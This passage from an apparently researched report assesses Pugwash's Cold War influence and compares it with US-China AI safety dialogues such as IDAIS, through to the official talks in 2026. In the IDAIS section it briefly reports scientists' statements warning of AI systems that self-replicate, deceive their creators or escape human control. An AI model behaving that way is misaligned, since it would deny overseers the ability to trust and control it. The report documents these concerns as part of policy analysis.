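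Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, then took charge of the contact, code-named PENNSYLVANIA. In an interview quoted in *McNamara and Pugwash*, he recalled asking a sceptical President Johnson to leave the matter to him. On 11 August Johnson approved a message for the Frenchmen to deliver. The United States would stop bombing North Vietnam if this led promptly to productive talks, public or secret, and it would assume that Hanoi would not take military advantage of the pause.

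Marcovich and Aubrac asked for a sign that Washington was serious. On 19 August Johnson agreed that American aircraft would not bomb within ten miles of Hanoi from 24 August to 4 September, which would also protect the two men on their next visit. The next day American aircraft flew about 200 sorties, more than on any previous day of the war, because bad weather had held up earlier missions. The raids did not break Johnson's promise, since the pause had not started, but they came at a terrible time for a peace offer. The second visit never took place. The channel stayed open until October but produced no talks.

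McNamara blamed American clumsiness, but he also admitted that the contact might never have had a real chance of leading to talks. Hanoi had started planning its Tet offensive in March or April, before the Paris meeting, and some Vietnamese officials expected to bargain from a stronger position after the offensive. One of them, Nguyen Khac Huynh, later told McNamara and other Americans that PENNSYLVANIA had not failed. He said it had convinced the foreign ministry that talks were coming and encouraged the people preparing for them.

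McNamara also credited the contact with laying the groundwork for the "San Antonio formula", a public version of the offer that he saw as the foundation for the later peace talks in Paris. He remembered Johnson announcing it in March 1968, after McNamara had left office, but Johnson gave the San Antonio speech on 29 September 1967, while McNamara was still defense secretary and the channel was still open. The correct date makes the link to PENNSYLVANIA more plausible, but the mistake also shows how much of this history depends on memory.

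Pugwash provided the meeting and the connection to Kissinger, but access to Hanoi, which no conference could have arranged, came from Aubrac's friendship with Ho. The episode is unusually well documented for a Pugwash contact, largely because the American government took it over and put its instructions in writing.

### Distance and self-criticism

Despite PENNSYLVANIA, the Johnson administration generally kept its distance from Pugwash because it feared political attack at home. This limited what the American participants could do with anything they learned from the Soviets. It may also help explain why the best case for influence concerns Soviet policy, where the scientists had better access to the leadership and the American government already agreed with the argument.

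Some of the harshest assessments came from inside Pugwash. In May 1981 thirty people, most of them veterans, met at the Weizmann Institute in Israel to discuss its future, and Pugwash printed their papers in its newsletter. William Epstein, a disarmament adviser, wrote that efforts to curb the arms race had failed and that Pugwash had failed with them. He thought that governments lacked the will to disarm and that only public pressure could create it. Francesco Calogero wanted Pugwash to stay private and believed that discreet contacts achieved far more than a few headlines would, but he described the influence that members gained by working through Pugwash as "marginal, perhaps negligible".

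Others criticised the methods. The physicists Rudolf Peierls and Carlo Schaerf complained that the working groups were often more amateurish than they should have been after nearly 25 years, and that their reports were repetitious and superficial. One cause was that each group had two or more conveners, for political balance, and none of them liked to prepare anything without consulting the others by post. Peierls and Schaerf proposed appointing a single organiser a year ahead, and letting a rapporteur write and sign an account of the discussion.

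Patricia Lindop was worried about who attended the annual conferences. Nobel laureates had made up 12.5% of participants in the first five years but about 2% in the latest period. Over the same time, the share of newcomers from the physical sciences had fallen from 60% to 30%, while the share from the social sciences had risen from 18% to 53%. These figures show that Pugwash was losing scientific prestige, but they are weak evidence about its influence, since a political scientist with contacts in a foreign ministry may be more useful than a laureate without them.

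The Israeli physicist Uzi Smilansky thought Pugwash had helped to launch nuclear arms negotiations because it had something new to offer at the time, but he doubted that it still did. He also suspected that outsiders were losing interest, and pointed out that Kissinger, McNamara and four other prominent politicians and former officials had been too busy to attend the symposium. McNamara's absence turned out to be weak evidence of lost interest, since he took part in 24 Pugwash meetings between 1982 and 2004.

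Rotblat and Calogero both defended the basic approach, and Rotblat claimed that Pugwash had played a role in negotiating a solution in Vietnam. That claim was generous, since the PENNSYLVANIA peace initiative failed. The critics were not neutral either, since most of them wanted changes and so had a reason to dwell on problems.

### Why influence is so hard to prove

The discretion that made people willing to talk also left historians with few records. According to Kraft and Sachse, Pugwash's leaders preferred to do business in person or by telephone and were wary of putting anything sensitive on paper. The minutes of their committee are mostly lists of agenda items. Many government files on nuclear policy remain classified, and Soviet decision-making was secretive even by the standards of the time. Pugwash also has no institutional archive (Rubinson 2019, *Pugwash literature review*), so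 researchers depend on collections such as Rotblat's papers in Cambridge.

Participants and people close to them wrote much of the early history. They knew things that nobody else did, but they naturally remembered the successes. Claims about Pugwash's influence could also grow over time, as they did for the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In his 1972 history, Rotblat wrote that he had spent several days on the telephone to Washington and Moscow and had won approval for an emergency meeting of scientists in London, but the crisis ended before they could meet. A 1989 *Financial Times* article went much further, reporting that American scientists had used British colleagues in Pugwash to send Moscow an offer to trade American missiles in Turkey for Soviet missiles in Cuba.

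Scholars also disagree about what should count as influence. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, distinguish direct influence on a policy from indirect influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make policy. They think Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence. Kraft and Sachse ask whether a friendship formed at a conference counts, or a private remark that someone later repeats to a minister. They suggest paying less attention to influence in this narrow sense and treating the long life of Pugwash as a sign that it was useful. Its survival is only weak evidence of that, because loyalty and habit can keep an organisation going long after governments have stopped listening to it.

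Scholars have studied the ABM Treaty closely because it looks like a success, but nobody has made a comparable study of the many Pugwash meetings after which nothing happened. The treaty can therefore show how private talks might change a policy, but not how often they do.

Secrecy can also hide successes. York said that for five or six years after the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Primakov and the Israeli official Shalheveth Freier were the main contact between Moscow and Israel. With the approval of both governments, they met at Pugwash conferences or used them as an alibi for meeting elsewhere. If York was right, this back channel lasted longer than PENNSYLVANIA, and readers of the published conference proceedings would not have known it existed.

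## Why is Pugwash proposed as a model for AI safety talks, and how far does the comparison hold?

Several writers want Chinese and Western scientists to discuss the dangers of AI as Pugwash participants once discussed nuclear weapons, but they differ on which parts of Pugwash to copy.

In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels is mainly interested in moral authority. The essay appeared in *Noema*, the magazine Gardels edits, after the third International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting, held in Venice in September 2024. The Berggruen Institute, which Gardels co-founded, hosted the meeting. Gardels argues that money and national security worries have handed AI to "the most ambitious and least cautious", and that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside can correct this. This role is closer to the 1955 manifesto, in which eminent people warned the world,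 than to Pugwash's small private workshops. Gardels also credits Pugwash with influence on five sets of arms agreements without explaining how it influenced them.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, mention Pugwash only briefly, as a famous case of scientists working to reduce the role of nuclear arms. They worry about AI in weapons and military command systems. They want places where AI researchers can learn how arms control specialists think about deterrence and verification, and where both groups can agree on a set of facts, but their argument doesn't involve confidentiality.

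*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives organisers practical advice. It covers talks between people from American and Chinese institutions, mostly with technical backgrounds and none representing a government, about the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI that does not do what its makers intend. Only some of the advice comes from Pugwash, and the rest comes from other scientific meetings, two handbooks of track II diplomacy and the writers' own knowledge. The handbooks mainly concern violent conflicts, often between groups inside one country, and the writers admit that they have little experience of AI safety dialogues.

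### The advice to organisers

The recommendation not to reveal who said what draws most directly on Pugwash. Guest and colleagues favour the Chatham House Rule because it lets people speak more freely, and they cite the Pugwash committee's belief that this was essential to its meetings. They add that a good proposal can become controversial once outsiders know who thought of it. But they also cite the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where scientists drew up safety guidelines for experiments with recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, the main organiser, thought that inviting journalists had stopped the guidelines from looking like the work of a secretive clique.

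Pugwash usually published its participants' names, but Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers of AI safety talks consider withholding some or all names from the public, though not from governments. This could protect an American from attacks at home for meeting Chinese colleagues, and it would keep one controversial guest from damaging the other participants' reputations. Pugwash's history supports the concern about publicity more than it supports withholding names. The Americans who hesitated to go to Moscow in 1960 worried about looking secretive as well as about publicity, and a leaked list would look much worse than a published one. Guest and colleagues are undecided, and suggest as a compromise that organisers name the participants who would benefit from being named and say openly that others are staying anonymous.

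Pugwash also relied on working groups, but the advice to use them comes from the handbooks, which recommend them for breaking a deadlock. The organisers choose a few people who have the right expertise, or who get on, and give them the question that is blocking progress. One handbook suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners might make progress where a wider group from the two countries could not. The IAPS report says much less about study groups and long workshop series, although Pugwash did its most specialised work in them. Its most relevant passage, on turnover, notes that new participants create more relationships, while people who meet repeatedly form stronger ones and already know the rules.

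Shared meals and excursions have support from both Pugwash and the handbooks, but the advice on facilitators comes only from the handbooks. Facilitators bring in research findings, clear up misunderstandings and comment on how the discussion is going. One facilitator broke a deadlock by pointing out that each side thought its own politics were messy and the other's orderly, so each was waiting for the other to move first.

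Pugwash's experience with Cyrus Eaton is a warning about funding, and the handbooks also advise against partisan funders. They recommend meeting on neutral ground, for which Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland. The location also matters for practical reasons, since visa problems kept some participants away from Pugwash meetings.

The case for inviting people from countries other than the United States and China rests mostly on writing about AI governance and on the writers' own reasoning. Such guests might make a meeting feel less like a contest between the two. But of the ten countries that produce the most AI research, only India is neither one of those two nor a clear American ally. A meeting that chose guests only for their expertise could therefore look like a Western gathering with a few Chinese guests. Organisers could invite more people from neutral countries, but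 the group would probably have less expertise.

The biggest difference from Pugwash is the subject. Pugwash existed largely to talk about weapons, whereas Guest and colleagues advise organisers to focus on accidents that could harm everyone and not to dwell on military uses of AI, because national security encourages people to think about winning. Fujimoto and Benz, however, want a meeting place for discussing those military uses. Their version would be closer to Pugwash and probably harder to run.

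### IDAIS and the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

IDAIS is a practical example of such a dialogue. Fynn Heide, one of the three writers of the IAPS report, helped develop the first meeting and then co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page by the research organisation FAR.AI. The report and the first meeting are both dated 31 October 2023.

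*Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the organisers' own record of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, lists four meetings, held at Ditchley Park near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. Each ended with a public statement in English and Chinese, signed by 19 to 32 people. In Beijing the signatories proposed red lines, including a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, deceive their creators or help build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice they called for an international body to bring national safety authorities together. The Shanghai statement was about AI systems that deceive people and escape their control.

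Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield signed all four IDAIS statements, so IDAIS has something like the stable core of a Pugwash study group. It issues public statements much more readily than Pugwash, whose founders reserved resolutions addressed to the world for rare occasions. A joint statement shows officials in both countries that prominent scientists share a worry. But drafting one takes time, and someone willing to explore a concession in private may not want to sign anything.

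The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. It is closer to ordinary track II diplomacy, with more foreign policy specialists and former officials. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has been a leading figure on the Tsinghua side and also signed three of the four IDAIS statements.

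| | Who attends | Attribution | Public output | Work between meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash in the Cold War | Scientists, later also soldiers, diplomats and policy scholars | Participants' names usually public, but not who said what | Reports, papers and committee statements | Study groups and workshop series on single subjects |
| IDAIS | AI scientists and governance experts, with some company staff and officials | Names appear under an agreed statement, but not who argued what | A joint statement after each meeting | No standing study groups on its public record |
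| Brookings-Tsinghua | American and Chinese specialists and former officials | Private sessions; some participants publish under their own names | Occasional articles and a glossary of AI terms | Joint work on the glossary |

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have few documented results. The scientists met senior Chinese officials and company executives in Beijing and Shanghai, and IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. It names no policy that followed, and officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything. The scientists also presented their proposals to a group of policymakers in Venice. IDAIS mentions no comparable session with American officials, so the series may have better access to the Chinese government than to the American one.

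IDAIS planned a fifth meeting for early 2026, but no statement seems to have appeared. Scientists from both sides could still meet elsewhere. In May 2026 Singapore organised its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names people from Huawei, Fudan University and Zhejiang University alongside others from Singapore and Japan. The exchange names its participants and publishes a report meant to encourage investment in safety research, which makes it more like an academic conference than a confidential dialogue.

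### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look for lessons for AI in the nuclear age. The same differences between AI and nuclear technology come up repeatedly. AI is software, it develops very quickly, private companies lead the work, and there is no general agreement about the danger. Hatz argues that the analogy can still be useful because it supplies concepts and warnings and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously.

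Most of the works in the review concern strategy, treaties, international agencies and safety regulation, so some of the objections matter less for private talks. For example, software is harder to inspect than uranium. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it matters less for a meeting of scientists, who don't have to inspect anything.

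The role of companies is a bigger problem. Governments built the nuclear weapons, so a physicist who changed his mind at a Pugwash meeting could try to persuade his own government. An AI researcher may have to persuade an employer whose competitors did not attend the talks. The IDAIS signatories include people from Anthropic, Zhipu AI, ByteDance and Stepfun, but nobody is listed as working for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The signatories' company ties also make it hard to accept Gardels's description of the whole group as disinterested.

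Many people inside the companies would welcome an international effort. More specifically, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. It asked the US government to support work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, and said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. A dialogue would therefore have plenty of willing participants, but competition might keep them from changing much when they got home. A company can still adopt a safety test without waiting for a treaty, and Guest and colleagues expect much of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately with their own organisations.

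A researcher who explains why a system is dangerous may reveal how to build a stronger one. Employers might therefore refuse to let staff attend, and the talks could speed up the development that worries the participants. Guest and colleagues recommend guidelines against sharing technical detail, careful selection of participants and a focus on conceptual questions. They add, reasonably, that the risk is easy to exaggerate, because researchers who want to share a discovery can already publish it, and American and Chinese participants are likely to be careful around each other anyway.

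Their further suggestion, that organisers might leave out researchers who are advancing the most capable systems, has a bigger drawback, since Pugwash was useful partly because its early participants understood the weapons. In the debate that led to the ABM Treaty, Americans could argue that extra warheads were cheaper than defences without explaining how to build either. Some questions about AI, such as when one country should warn another about an accident, can also be discussed without revealing technical details, but others require more disclosure. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. It found that more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

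Chinese participants will probably have closer ties to their government than American ones do. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for instance, develops advanced models with public money, and its chairman and director have both signed IDAIS statements. Guest and colleagues reply that Pugwash had the same imbalance with its Soviet participants. The precedent is a good one because those scientists were valuable partly for their access to their leaders. It also suggests that Western participants should expect their remarks to reach Beijing. China had little to do with Pugwash during the Cold War, and Guest and colleagues think the Soviet Union of that time may be a better guide to today's China than Cold War China is.

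The ABM Treaty came eight years after American scientists first proposed to Soviet colleagues that missile defences be limited. AI could change greatly in that time, and Fujimoto and Benz warn that the technology may move on while negotiators are still talking. They suspect that it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without limiting what anyone may build. Private talks can move faster than treaties. Pugwash held its first workshop on missiles in Europe less than six weeks after NATO decided to deploy them.

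Any AI treaty would need verification. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons. No comparable test can show that an AI system will behave safely. They see a closer parallel in the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification regime after decades of talks, partly because companies do much of the research and most of it has peaceful uses too. Hatz cites a more hopeful study, in which Mauricio Baker concludes that verification may be manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips. A small technical group could usefully work on this disagreement for years, much as the Pugwash chemical weapons group worked on inspections.

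Physicists in 1957 already accepted that nuclear weapons could destroy a city, but several of the scholars whom Hatz reviews find no such consensus about AI. The IDAIS statements may make agreement look wider than it is, since scientists who doubt that AI could be catastrophic are unlikely to attend or sign. In the missile defence debate, the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation changed his mind, which mattered because he had started out as a sceptic. If organisers invite only people who are already worried, the participants can coordinate their advice, but there will be no sceptics present to persuade.

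### Official talks in 2026

The American and Chinese governments have now begun to discuss AI directly. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue when Trump visited China in May 2026. After Xi visited Washington in September, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the next round would be in November and that the two sides would set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

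Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they still agreed on "minimum guardrails", but does not explain what these are. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that both leaders wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place.

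Relations could easily get worse. The United States tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said this would test the détente.

There is no public evidence that IDAIS or the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue brought about any of these agreements. The Venice signatories called for incident reporting in 2024, two years before the governments announced their channel, but a hotline is an obvious idea with a long Cold War history.

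Unofficial talks may be more useful now for working out what the leaders' promises mean. According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Trump said in November that they had not discussed a definition. To use the incident channel, both sides will also need some shared idea of what counts as an incident, and officers will need to know what human involvement requires when software chooses targets at high speed. A small group of specialists could draft answers between official rounds without committing either government. Guest and colleagues recommended in 2023 that experts write a shared glossary of AI safety terms, because an earlier glossary seems to have helped Americans and Chinese cooperate on nuclear security.
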